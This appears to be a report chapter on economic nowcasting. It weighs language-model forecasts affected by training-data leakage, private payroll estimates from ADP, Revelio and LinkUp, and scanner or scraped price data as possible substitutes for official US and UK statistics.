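The model missed the start of the 2020 recession and predicted growth in both quarters of 2022 when GDP fell. It eventually estimated a collapse for the second quarter of 2020, but its nowcast first plunged to −143 percent in early May, when the April payroll figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and ADP arrived. An annual growth rate cannot go below −100 percent, which would mean an economy producing nothing, but a linear model has no such limit.

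Even this record benefits from hindsight. Almuzara and colleagues used the right data vintages, but their model contains a "COVID" factor that switches on in March 2020 and off after September, which nobody could have built in March 2020. They acknowledge this and call the results "historical reconstructions".

Machine learning might do better than classical models in a recession, but the evidence is mixed. *Predictive economics* (2025) reports that machine learning's advantage is largest at long horizons and near turning points, and that it can fade when the structure of the economy changes. These findings are compatible because an ordinary recession, unlike a pandemic, resembles earlier ones.

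### Why a language model can "predict" the past

A tester can test a regression on a past date by deleting later data and refitting the model. This isn't easy with a large language model, because retraining one for each past date would cost far too much, so testers have usually told the model to ignore everything after a certain day. An early study of this general kind, *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2023), found that a Google model forecast US inflation more accurately than a panel of professional forecasters for most of 2019 to 2023, a period the model's training text could already have covered.

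Telling a language model to ignore later data does not work. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent of the time for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 percent of the time.

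They also argue on theoretical grounds that if the outcome was in the training text, even perfect accuracy can't show whether the model's answers came from skill or memory. A poor answer is also inconclusive, since the model might be imitating an ignorant forecaster. Removing names and dates from the input doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-4o identified a furniture company, the quarter and the year from an earnings call after the researchers had removed names, dates and numbers.

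*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), by two economists at Russia's central bank, checks whether a model obeys an instruction not to use knowledge from after a given date. The economists give the model a few economic statistics, a current date and the cutoff date, then change only the current date, to one far beyond the model's release. The forecasts should stay the same if the model is following its instructions, but they changed, and none of the models tested passed.

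One of their examples shows why a single good forecast is weak evidence. They prompted a model called Kimi-K2 as if it were May 2005, gave it growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate of 3 percent, and asked for the rate a year later. It predicted 5.0 percent, which was exactly right. Its explanation was steady quarter-point rises at eight meetings, which a competent economist might also have predicted in 2005.

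Language models have trouble with vintages too. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US statistics. It was accurate on unemployment and consumer prices back to the Second World War, but much worse on quarterly GDP growth. Its GDP answers blended the first estimate with later revisions, whichever one the researchers asked for. It also often treated figures as already published on dates before their release. A tester who asks it to forecast as of a past date therefore can't be sure which numbers it is using.

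The cleanest test is to ask a model about months that have not yet been measured. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, without web access, for current US inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also asked it, after the fact, to nowcast each month from January 2019 to April 2024 as if that month were the present. They compared its answers with the daily inflation nowcast of the Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors, and how often each nowcast got the direction of change wrong.

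| Months | GPT-4 Turbo: error | Cleveland Fed: error | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong direction | Cleveland Fed: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019–Apr 2023, within the training data | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023–Apr 2024, after the training data | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024–June 2025, asked live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

Inflation was calmer in the later periods, so the fair comparison is between the two nowcasts in each row. The language model's mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's within the training data and 7.3 times the Cleveland Fed's in the live test. In one especially clear leak of later data, GPT-4 Turbo was asked as of May 2021 to forecast inflation a year ahead and gave 8.6 percent in about a sixth of its answers. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous decade, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5 percent.

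### Language models in live tests

Newer models that can search the web have done much better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four such models nowcast 16 US indicators every hour before releases between December 2025 and May 2026. The score compares each nowcast with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists, and gives most weight to the indicators that move share prices most. Matching the consensus scores 0, and perfectly predicting the market's reaction scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.004, about level with the consensus. The other three did worse than the consensus, though two beat a standard model that projects each series from its own past.

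The agents did well on production and housing and poorly on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE index accounted for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall. Every model roughly matched the consensus on the labour market. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents were copying published forecasts and found no evidence that they were.

In another test, each agent bet a simulated dollar every hour on its latest nowcast. On GDP, three of the four agents beat the Atlanta Fed's model, and only the New York Fed's model beat all four agents. But GPT-5's 1,423 hourly bets in one of these GDP contests all depended on a single release, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,423.

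The agent's setup also matters. In July and August 2026, the researchers compared a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a team in which one copy of the model did the research and another checked it. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020. The team departed less from the consensus, and its departures were in the right direction 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the single agent.

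The six months of live testing covered only about five releases of each monthly indicator and no recession. An agency that wanted sixty monthly comparisons before trusting a language model would have to wait five years, because it can't use past data for them. The developer would also have to keep the model available and unchanged throughout.

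## Can private payroll data stand in for the monthly jobs report?

The monthly jobs survey is the official survey that private data have the best chance of replacing. Payroll companies already have the job counts that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to ask employers for, and ADP usually publishes its estimate a day or two before the Bureau's. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, and LinkUp, which collects job advertisements, also estimate the monthly change in jobs, but from very different records.

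### Payrolls, online profiles and job advertisements

ADP's estimate starts from the payrolls of over 500,000 employers. Brynjolfsson and Richardson (2025), in *How representative is ADP employment data?*, describe how the company turns those records into a national estimate. (Richardson is ADP's chief economist, and Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, helps to produce the estimate.) For the week that includes the 12th of the month, ADP counts the people on each client's payroll. It sorts the clients into cells by industry, state and size, and weights each cell by its share of jobs in the tax records that also supply the official benchmark. It then corrects for the kind of firm that hires ADP. Such firms are probably more profitable than others and tend to grow faster, so ADP adjusts their growth rates to match the tax records. In outline,

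$$\hat g_t=\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,(g_{c,t}-b_c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of jobs in cell $c$, $N$ is the total, $g_{c,t}$ is growth among ADP's clients in the cell this month, and $b_c$ is the amount by which clients there have outgrown other employers in the past.

Suppose an economy has 10 million factory jobs and 30 million service jobs. ADP's clients are split evenly between the two sectors, and their payrolls grow by 0.1 percent in factories and 0.3 percent in services. The raw average is 0.2 percent, or 80,000 jobs. Weighting by each sector's share of jobs raises that to 0.25 percent, or 100,000 jobs. If clients usually outgrow other firms by 0.15 points a month, correcting for this lowers the estimate to 40,000. Here the correction for faster growth changes the estimate more than the weighting does. It is also harder to get right, because it comes from past tax records and the gap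 between clients and other firms can change. With about 134 million private jobs, an error of 0.05 points in this correction would shift the estimate by 67,000 jobs a month.

ADP has published its employment estimate since 2006, but until 2022 it was a modelled forecast of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' number. The current version is meant to measure private employment independently, though many traders who use it still judge it by how well it predicts the official number.

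Revelio uses online profiles instead of payroll records. It collects about 104 million of them from LinkedIn and similar networking sites, covering some 65 percent of the US workforce. According to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), Revelio removes fake and duplicate accounts, drops companies with fewer than five profiles, and uses machine learning to help assign each job an industry and an occupation. People are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so another model compares old snapshots of each company's workforce with later ones to predict the hires and departures not yet shown. Estimates for the newest month, which are the most in demand, depend most on these predictions. Revelio then weights the profiles to correct for uneven coverage. If only a quarter of the nurses in Vermont have a profile, each profile counts as four nurses.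 The coverage rates come partly from company filings and partly from another Bureau survey, of occupations and wages.

LinkUp collects job listings from employers' own websites and does not count jobs. LinkUp's *Non Farm Payroll Methodology* explains how to turn those listings into a jobs number. The user averages the percentage changes in active and newly created listings, then uses that average to look up an adjustment to the Bureau's previous monthly figure. The method therefore needs the last official number to forecast the next one.

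### Four years of comparisons

The Richmond Fed compared the three firms' estimates with the Bureau's from 2022 to 2025. It reported most results as percentages, which convert exactly into months out of 48.

| Agreement with the Bureau's monthly change | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.798 | 0.691 | 0.530 |
| Same direction | 43 months | 43 months | 45 months |
| Within 50 percent | 31 months | 22 months | about half of months |
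| Within 25 percent | 22 months | 11 months | a quarter to a third |
| Within 10 percent | 8 months | 2 months | about a tenth |

The last three LinkUp entries must be fractions, although the Richmond Fed prints them as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in rows where the other entries are percentages. If they were percentages, LinkUp would have come within 50 percent of the official figure in only one month out of 200. But the Richmond Fed writes that LinkUp fell inside these ranges more often than Revelio, and came within 25 percent about one month in four.

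ADP has the best record of the three, though it was within 10 percent of the Bureau's figure in only one month in six. The agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it looks. In Pew Research Center's *How ADP employment data compares with official BLS jobs reports* (2025), the Bureau's count of private jobs fell in only two of the 44 months from January 2022 to August 2025, so predicting an increase every month would have been right 42 times.

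Pew also finds that the two series have an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would mean that ADP's series predicts the Bureau's perfectly). This compares employment levels, which have risen in most months since 2010 in both series, so a high value is almost guaranteed. It is little evidence of whether ADP's data can distinguish a strong month for jobs from a weak one.

The ranking also depends on the period and on who calculates the correlations. In Revelio's document, the correlation with the Bureau's survey from January 2021 to July 2025 is 0.80 for Revelio and 0.70 for ADP, though Revelio's figure appears elsewhere in the document as 0.74. The Richmond Fed's window leaves out 2021, when monthly gains were very large, and with about 50 observations a few such months can determine the ranking. The Richmond Fed also appears to use revised values, since its figures for October 2024 match the ones Pew collected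 a year later. People using these estimates in real time had only the first published values.

By that stricter test, ADP has a poor reputation among forecasters. Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics called its record "dire," with an average miss of 87,000 jobs since the 2022 redesign and a largest miss of 348,000 (Fortune, 2025). GlobalData, which owns LinkUp, advertises a much better record, saying that forecasts using LinkUp's job listings beat the consensus of professional forecasters 65 percent of the time over two years, with errors 30 percent smaller. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it concerns the first published jobs figure, which matters more to traders than to an agency looking for a replacement.

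### The same payroll records gave two answers in April 2020

In April 2020 the Bureau counted 19.6 million private jobs lost, while ADP's series shows a loss of 6.1 million. The Richmond Fed treats this gap as evidence that private sources are least precise in the volatile periods when policymakers most need them. Pew's monthly figures show that in May the Bureau's count rose by 3.1 million while ADP's fell by another 3.2 million, yet by July the two were only about 600,000 apart.

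Much of the gap probably comes from how each source defines employment. The Bureau counts people who received pay for the pay period. ADP can count either the people it paid or everyone still on a client's books, and its published report relies heavily on the second, "active" count, which is steadier and tracks the tax records better in normal times. During the pandemic many employers kept workers on the books without paying them, so ADP's active count still included people, such as waiters on unpaid leave, whom the Bureau's survey left out.

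Federal Reserve staff were using ADP's records at the time, and the data worked for them. Their weekly estimates showed large declines in late March 2020, more than a month before the Bureau's report did, according to the IMF's *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy* (2025). Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data* (2026) that when the Fed's rate-setting committee met in late April, the latest official report showed 700,000 jobs lost. The staff's ADP estimates, which covered paid as well as active workers, showed far greater losses. The Bureau's next release, on 8 May, confirmed the larger losses.

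So the records were good enough but the published series was not, because only someone with access to the records could see that the active count had stopped meaning what it usually meant and switch to the paid count. Nobody saw the 6.1 million figure at the time either, because it comes from the series that ADP redesigned in 2022 and extended back to 2010.

Other private sources also have gaps. Vanguard (2026), an investment company that tracks hiring through the retirement plans it runs, warns that its series will be inaccurate in periods of extreme job loss because the data include too few workers in face-to-face services.

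### When two estimates disagree

Estimates for February 2026 differed on whether employment had risen or fallen. After the March release, Vanguard reported the Bureau's figure as a loss of 133,000 jobs. *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports 17k U.S. Jobs Shed in February* put the loss at 17,000. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) reported that, on ADP's weekly tracker, private employers added an average of 15,500 jobs a week in the four weeks to 21 February, or about 62,000 in all. The Bureau then reported a gain of 178,000 for March.

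The comparisons above all count a private firm as wrong when it misses the Bureau's number, but that number is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 74,000 jobs. Suppose employers added 100,000 jobs and a payroll company correctly reported that number. Its figure would fall within 10 percent of the Bureau's in only about one month in nine, and the average gap between them would be about 59,000 jobs. ADP's one month in six looks respectable by comparison, though some very large monthly gains in 2022 helped it by widening the 10 percent range.

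The same reasoning gives a rough size for ADP's own error. If both errors follow a normal curve and are unrelated, the average miss is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the gap, so in thousands of jobs

$$\sigma_{\text{ADP}}\approx\sqrt{\left(\frac{87}{0.8}\right)^2-74^2}\approx 80$$

That is only slightly worse than the survey. The assumptions are generous, since a miss of 348,000 would almost never happen if errors followed a normal curve, and an unrepresentative client list can bias the estimate in the same direction for months. Even so, most of ADP's bad reputation could come from comparing one noisy estimate with another.

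The Bureau's and ADP's counts sometimes differ without either being wrong. In October 2024 the Bureau counted 1,000 private jobs lost, while ADP counted 221,000 gained. Two hurricanes and a long strike at Boeing occurred in that period. People off work without pay drop out of the Bureau's count but can stay in ADP's, which may explain a good part of the difference.

Private sources can disagree about whether employment rose or fell, so adding more of them doesn't settle the question. During the 2025 shutdown, when there was no official figure for September, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs that month and Revelio a gain of 60,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026).

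Nobody finds out whether the survey or a private estimate was right about a single month, because the yearly benchmark corrects only the level of employment. Decker (2025), in *Comments on the payroll data*, would therefore judge both by the size of their benchmark revisions.

### The 2025 benchmark correction

By that standard the survey did badly in the year to March 2025. In September 2025 the Bureau preliminarily estimated that the survey had overcounted jobs by 911,000. The final correction was 862,000 (898,000 after seasonal adjustment), the largest downward revision in recent history according to MNI (2026), a financial news service.

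ADP's published series showed no sign of the coming correction. In the figures Pew collected in autumn 2025, before the Bureau applied it, private employment grew over those twelve months by 1.47 million in the Bureau's count and 1.85 million in ADP's. Tax records then showed that the official growth figure was far too high, so ADP's was less accurate than the survey it might replace. ADP benchmarks its series to the same records, and its own correction seems to have been bigger. According to Daly's slides, *Private Canaries* (2026), ADP's employment level was 1.4 million below the Bureau's in August 2025 and about 3 million below in January 2026, even though the Bureau had just lowered its own count.

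Fed governor Christopher Waller warned in August 2025 that the benchmark revision would lower the official figures by about 60,000 jobs a month, or 720,000 over the year (reported in MNI, 2025). He based this estimate on publicly available quarterly tax records through the end of 2024.

Brynjolfsson and Richardson report a result more favorable to ADP for the first half of 2025. Over those six months, the Bureau's monthly revisions removed about 488,000 jobs from its initial estimates and left its total 14,000 above ADP's, while ADP's own revisions came to a net 2,000. ADP therefore predicted the Bureau's revised figures well, but that is a different test from matching the benchmark. The later benchmark correction covered January to March 2025 and removed roughly another 75,000 jobs from each of those months, before changes to the seasonal factors, so the revised figures that ADP had closely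 matched were still too high.

### Private Canaries

The fullest recent argument for private data is *Private Canaries*, a paper presented in New York in March 2026. Three of its five authors work for the companies whose data it tests: Nela Richardson of ADP, Fiona Greig of Vanguard and Michael Feroli of JP Morgan (Chicago Booth, *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* programme, 2026). The other two, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Anil Kashyap, are academics.

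Researchers built an index from ADP's employment records, Vanguard's retirement accounts and JPMorgan's checking accounts. Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* reports that adding this index to official data improved forecasts of the Bureau's first estimate of private job growth, the estimate after two monthly revisions, and job growth six months ahead. The information on pay and income also helped to predict consumer inflation. For official statistics, the result for revised estimates matters most. If private data help to predict a figure after late survey replies come in, they contain information that the Bureau doesn't yet have when it publishes its first estimate. The researchers think this information is mostly about small firms and lower-paid workers, groups the surveys cover less well.

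The findings call for caution, partly because the paper leaves out the pandemic. ADP describes the history it supplied as a "historical simulation", so at least part of the test uses figures that today's method would have produced for years before ADP adopted it. The authors' employers also gain if the data look valuable. The findings may still be right, and outsiders can repeat some of the work because ADP has posted its simulated history. In a 2023 talk, *The Importance of Private Sector Data to Federal Statistics*, Greig had already acknowledged drawbacks of private data, including unpredictable release dates, no access to the underlying records, unrepresentative samples and opaque methods. Vanguard has since dealt with the release dates by publishing on the Tuesday before each jobs report (Vanguard (2026)).

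The paper's main example is the summer of 2025, when the Bureau's first reports for May and June showed solid job growth while ADP's data were weakening. The authors suggest that if the Fed had given the private data more weight, it might have justified cutting interest rates by a quarter of a point earlier than it did. Waller cited ADP's data at the time and voted for a cut in July. But almost half of the roughly 280,000-job revision to May and June was in state and local government, mainly education. ADP doesn't cover government workers, so its data could not have shown that part of the revision in advance.

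Daly, one of the paper's two official discussants, called private data "unequivocally" helpful for policy but doubted that more of it would have changed the decision. In June 2025, committee members' forecasts of that year's inflation ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 percent, mostly because nobody knew what tariffs would do, and clearer job market data would not have resolved that uncertainty. Daly also noted that the Bureau's revisions have been getting smaller, and asked for cases to be added to the paper where trusting the private data would have led to a mistake.

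Private payroll data may have misled policymakers in late 2025. The Richmond Fed notes that in three of the last six months of that year, ADP showed job losses where the Bureau of Labor Statistics found gains. The shutdown had made official data scarce, Fed officials were watching ADP's figures, and in December they cut rates for the third meeting in a row. By June 2026, Axios (2026) described that cut as probably a mistake. It is impossible to say how much ADP influenced the decision, and the inflation outlook also mattered. The paper should still include this case alongside the one where private data look good.

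The other discussant, Anna Paulson of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"* (2026) that long public series are especially valuable for spotting the next recession. She counts 12 recessions since 1950. ADP's current series starts in 2010 and contains one, and it missed two thirds of the job losses in that recession.

### Which levels of dependence the record supports

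Reading private figures alongside official ones (level 1) is easy to defend, provided people treat ADP's number as a second noisy estimate and don't read much into a single month. Not everyone agrees. In *Our Experience Using Alternative Data as Financial Market Economists*, Mericle (2024), the chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, told a federal advisory committee that most alternative data is "misleading more often than it is informative", but made an exception for the pandemic, when the swings were huge.

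The evidence is best for level 2, where private records feed a public method. Fed economists showed in Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2018) that ADP's individual records help to forecast the labour market, and Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, made the case for combining them with the Bureau's survey. A calculation with the rough figures above gives an idea of the gain. Averaging two estimates with standard errors of 74,000 and 80,000, in the best proportions, gives

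$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/74^2+1/80^2}}\approx 54$$

thousand jobs. To get the same precision from the survey alone, the Bureau would need nearly twice as many employers. The gain would be smaller if the two sources' errors were related. Some of ADP's clients are presumably in the Bureau's sample as well, and Decker notes that nobody knows how many.

Decker, who worked on both papers, strongly prefers giving the Bureau payroll firms' raw records to using the totals they publish. Firms produce their published estimates for their own purposes, and choices such as ADP's growth correction determine how well an estimate does against the benchmark. With the records, the Bureau could make those choices itself, check for overlap, and combine several firms' data before adding anything up. Decker thinks the largest payroll companies together could cover at least a third of US jobs. The Chicago Fed already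 does something similar on a small scale. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines the official household survey with online job postings, Google searches and other series to forecast the unemployment rate twice a month. The method is public, but the forecast doesn't enter any official figure.

Level 3 looks much weaker. A vendor's estimate would most obviously go into the birth-death model, which accounts for firms opening and closing, but a payroll company is badly placed to supply it. When a client disappears from its books, the client may have gone bankrupt or just switched to a cheaper provider. Decker suggests detecting new and closed businesses through their customers, using card transactions or phone data, but even that would need a separate method for each industry. Public data would help sooner. Decker calculates that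 the birth-death forecast for a year typically misses by 315,000 jobs, and that adding the Bureau's own figures on opening and closing firms, as available by July, cuts the error to 230,000.

No evidence in the record supports level 4. ADP's report leaves out government workers, who hold about 14 percent of the jobs in the official count, and has far less local and industry detail than the Bureau's. Revelio covers government workers, but it covers blue-collar workers and small firms poorly and relies on a model to fill in the latest month. Small errors can also add up over time. Intuit, which makes the accounting software QuickBooks, publishes a monthly jobs index for businesses with one to nine employees. The Richmond Fed matched the index to a yearly government count in 2015 and then let it run without further adjustment. It stayed close until 2017, then drifted, and by 2023 it was off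 by about 680,000 jobs, or 4.8 percent of all jobs at such firms.

Level 2 depends on companies being willing to share their records. ADP used to share some of its data with the Federal Reserve but had stopped by November 2025.

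## Can online prices and purchased sales records stand in for the price survey?

The consumer price index, the main official measure of US inflation, already uses purchased data, unlike the jobs figure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 100,000 prices of goods and services and about 8,000 rents each month, mostly by visit or phone. It then averages the price changes, weighting each category by how much households spend on it.

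Collecting prices this way is expensive, and in 2025 the Bureau stopped collecting them in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and suspended about 15 percent of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas. In a simulation, dropping the three cities changed the estimate of yearly inflation by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. The Bureau hasn't measured how the cuts affected figures for individual regions or categories.

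Any replacement data need to be right the first time. The jobs figure is corrected each year using tax records, but nobody has a complete count of prices to correct the price index against. The Bureau doesn't revise the headline index unless it finds a significant error, as Fox, Levell and O'Connell note in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (2025). Many benefits and some contract wages rise with the index, so an error in it changes what people are paid.

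### Three substitutes for a price collector

Scanner records from shop tills show what customers paid and also how much they bought, which a price collector can't learn from looking at a shelf. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to leave loyalty-card and multi-buy prices out of its grocery figures because it didn't know how many shoppers got them. Scanner records include those discounts, according to ONS (2026). Their main weakness is coverage. Fast-moving consumer goods, such as food and toiletries, make up about 15 percent of household spending, according to Fox and colleagues, and a supermarket's tills record no rents and few services. ONS also gets data only from retailers that agree to share them.

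Web scraping, in which a program copies prices from websites, covers some of the services that till records miss, such as airfares and phone plans. But a website shows the price a shop is asking, not how many people paid it, and may leave out loyalty discounts. An index built from prices alone gives a product that hardly anyone buys the same weight as a bestseller. Scraping also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Bureau must promise confidentiality to the businesses whose data it uses and cannot scrape a site without the owner's permission, according to the National Academies' expert panel report *Modernizing the Consumer Price Index for the 21st Century* (2022).

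The third substitute is a file of transactions bought from a vendor. For new cars, the Bureau of Labor Statistics buys about 250,000 sales records a month from J.D. Power, a market research company. According to the Bureau's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, each record has the price paid, any rebate and details of the vehicle. These are much better data than a sticker price, but they come only from dealers who take part. To meet its publication deadline, the Bureau also leaves out up to about 9 percent of each month's sales, which it found made no significant difference. J.D. Power describes the data as "neither all-inclusive nor guaranteed" in a disclaimer that the Bureau reproduces.

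These sources are of little help in measuring housing costs, which make up more than a third of the US index. The Bureau follows the rents of the same homes over time, including homes whose tenants haven't moved for years. Rental listings show the rents landlords are asking new tenants to pay, which can rise or fall well before most people's rent does.

### How software sorts the products

A scraped file might list a million products under the shops' own names, and each one must be assigned to an official category. Machine-learning classifiers assign most of them. People label a set of examples by hand, the model learns which words or images go with which category, and it then labels the rest. The software company Adobe (2024) combines machine learning with manual sorting for its price index. Alphacast's *National Bureau of Statistics have been measuring inflation with the same method*, a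 vendor's account of its product, describes language and image models that sort products from online shops into the international categories statistical offices use.

Products that a classifier puts in the wrong category can distort a price index if their inflation differs much from that of the other products. Suppose coffee prices are up 2 percent, and 5 percent of the products filed under coffee are really coffee machines, whose prices are down 8 percent. The coffee index then rises by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5 percent, half a percentage point too little. Accuracy across all products wouldn't reveal the problem, because a classifier may be right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes can still be concentrated in one category. New products are a particular risk because the model learned from last year's product names.

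ONS makes the sorting easier by using broader groups for scanner data than for its shop visits. One group covers nearly all forms of rice, from basmati to rice cakes. ONS compares each product only with itself in other months, so a mixed group doesn't on its own distort the price change.

### Why an index can drift when nothing has changed

Products come and go quickly. In the British shopping data from 2012 to 2019 that Fox and colleagues studied, only 32 percent of spending in the final month went on products that people had also bought in the first month. Comparisons with a fixed starting month therefore become less representative over time. The obvious solution is to compare each month with the one before and multiply the changes together, which gives a chained index.

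A standard formula for each link is the Törnqvist index:

$$P_{t-1,t}=\prod_n\left(\frac{p_{n,t}}{p_{n,t-1}}\right)^{\frac{1}{2}(s_{n,t-1}+s_{n,t})}$$

Here $p_{n,t}$ is the price of product $n$ in month $t$ and $s_{n,t}$ is its share of spending. Using spending from both months accounts for shoppers switching to products that have become cheaper.

*Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert 2021) gives an example of how price indexes built from scanner data can go wrong. The example, based on a Dutch detergent whose sales rose about a thousandfold when its price halved, has two products. One goes on sale for a month, while the other always costs 1 and sells 100 units every month.

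| Month | Price | Units sold | Share of spending | Chained Törnqvist index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 9.1% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 96.2% | 0.694 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.972 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 10 | 9.1% | 0.972 |

By month 4 every price and quantity is back where it started, but the index is still 2.8 percent lower. When the price of detergent fell, its weight was 52.6 percent, the average of 9.1 and 96.2 percent. When the price rose again, shoppers had already stocked up and bought almost none, so the weight was only 48.6 percent. The index stayed lower because the fall counted for more than the rise. This gap is called chain drift, and ten such sales would lower the index by about a quarter.

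Other formulas can drift much further. The chained Laspeyres index, which uses only the earlier month's quantities, rises 87 percent in Diewert's example. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox found that this formula could produce price increases of up to 9,548 percent with weekly supermarket data.

The problem is also serious in monthly data on a whole sector. For the British goods, Fox and colleagues calculated a total price change of −16 percent over eight years with a chained Törnqvist index and +2.5 percent with a method designed to avoid drift. The second method, known as GEKS-Törnqvist, compares two months through every possible link month in a window of $T$ months and takes the geometric average:

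$$P^{\text{GEKS}}_{1,t}=\prod_{l=1}^{T}\big(P_{1,l}\,P_{l,t}\big)^{1/T}$$

In the example, with a window of all four months, the index is 0.993 in month 3 and exactly 1 in month 4. ONS uses a 25-month window. Each new month of data changes the results for earlier months, and an agency that doesn't revise its figures can't publish those changes. Agencies therefore splice successive windows together, which brings back a little drift. Fox and colleagues found that a 25-month window performs comparatively well, and that most of the remaining trouble comes from categories with high product turnover.

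A vendor's index could contain this error, and its customers could not tell without the prices and quantities needed to calculate the index another way.

### What statistical offices have adopted

US officials have used outside data for some prices since the 1980s, according to BLS staff members Konny, Williams and Friedman. The recent changes go further because they drop survey prices for whole categories. BLS announced two of them, for leased vehicles and wireless telephone service, in *Recent and upcoming methodology changes* (2025). The table adds new vehicles, which switched in 2022, and Britain's groceries.

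| Category | Replacement for survey prices | First month | Share of national index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US new vehicles | J.D. Power sales records | Spring 2022 | 3.8% |
| US leased vehicles | A vendor's transaction records | April 2025 | 0.4% |
| US wireless telephone service | A vendor's list of advertised plans | July 2025 | 1.3% |
| UK groceries, about half the market | Supermarket scanner records | February 2026 | About 6–7.5% |

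The three US categories make up about 5.6 percent of the index. The data for leases are clearly better now that the Bureau has records of actual deals. Price collectors used to visit dealers and work out a monthly payment from a long list of items, including the dealer's own estimate of the usual markup and discount.

BLS's *Use of alternative data and methods in the CPI for wireless telephone services* (2025) describes the more complicated method used for wireless service. A market research firm collects the advertised prices and features of nearly every plan on sale, partly by scraping. These data don't include how many people have each plan, so the Bureau also buys a household survey to estimate spending on groups of similar plans. The Bureau then splits each group's spending equally among its plans. If a group with 12 percent of spending contains four plans, each gets 3 percent, even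 if nearly all the group's customers have the same one.

Each month the Bureau then fits a regression that predicts a plan's price from features such as its data allowance. This kind of model, called hedonic, separates price rises from improvements in the service. The Bureau uses the predictions to estimate what a new plan would have cost last month and what a discontinued plan would cost now. The published index uses predicted prices for every plan, even when the Bureau knows the actual price.

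One category of US inflation is now estimated entirely by a model that uses scraped data and a private survey. This is level 2 dependence, because the Bureau sees the plan data, runs the regression itself and publishes the method. Each month its staff check whether the vendor has changed how it codes the data. It would be level 3 if a vendor ran the model.

The National Academies panel called the case for such data compelling, but warned that a vendor might change or discontinue a source, or might have cleaned the data in ways that don't suit a price index. It wanted the Bureau, the Census Bureau and other agencies to negotiate contracts together, so that a company would deal with the government once. Agencies could also offer companies something in return, as the Dutch statistical office did when it sent some of its indexes to the firms that supplied data. The panel also wanted users to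 know the specific sources behind each component and the terms on which the Bureau got them. The Bureau has only partly done this, since it names J.D. Power but describes its wireless suppliers only as market research firms.

In research on televisions and phone service, BLS staff write that the agency plans to base some indexes on outside data, where suitable and cost-effective, and to reconsider its reliance on probability samples.

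Britain ran its grocery scanner data alongside the old series for a year before the switch. About 300 million price points a month, from more than a billion items sold, replaced 25,000 prices that collectors had gathered in shops. ONS calculated that the new data would have lowered the yearly inflation rate by an average of only 0.03 percentage points between 2020 and mid-2025. But they would have raised it by 0.03 to 0.04 points in 2020 and 2021, and lowered it by 0.06 to 0.09 points from 2022 to 2024. The published rate would have been different at one decimal place in 39 of 66 months. ONS thinks discounts explain much of these differences, because shops offered fewer promotions early in the pandemic and shoppers made more use of loyalty prices later.

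The switch has probably improved the official estimate, but outside researchers can check less of it. ONS says it is ending publication of the individual price quotes behind its food and drink figures and has designed aggregate tables to replace them.

India planned to use online sources more widely in the new consumer price index it scheduled for February 2026. Business Standard's *New CPI series to use e-commerce, online sources for price data* (2025) reports that the statistics ministry would add prices from e-commerce sites in 12 cities of more than 2.5 million people and collect airfares, telephone charges and streaming subscriptions from the web. Rail fares, fuel prices and postal charges would come from the government bodies responsible for them. The article does not give the share of the basket that any of these sources would cover. Since shop visits continue and most of the new data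 are prices without quantities, the change looks more like an extension of the survey than a replacement.

Fox and colleagues report that retail chains in Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland share their sales data with statistical offices. These countries, like Britain, process the data with a public method.

### Private indexes of inflation

Several private organisations have built complete inflation indexes. The best-known early one is the Billion Prices Project, which the economists Roberto Rigobon and Alberto Cavallo launched at MIT. *How new online tool accurately measures inflation* (Dizikes, 2011) reported that the project was tracking more than 5 million items on the web. The project became famous for showing that Argentina's official index was false. According to Advisor Perspectives, it also showed that scraped prices could replicate official inflation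 measures, but it is now inactive.

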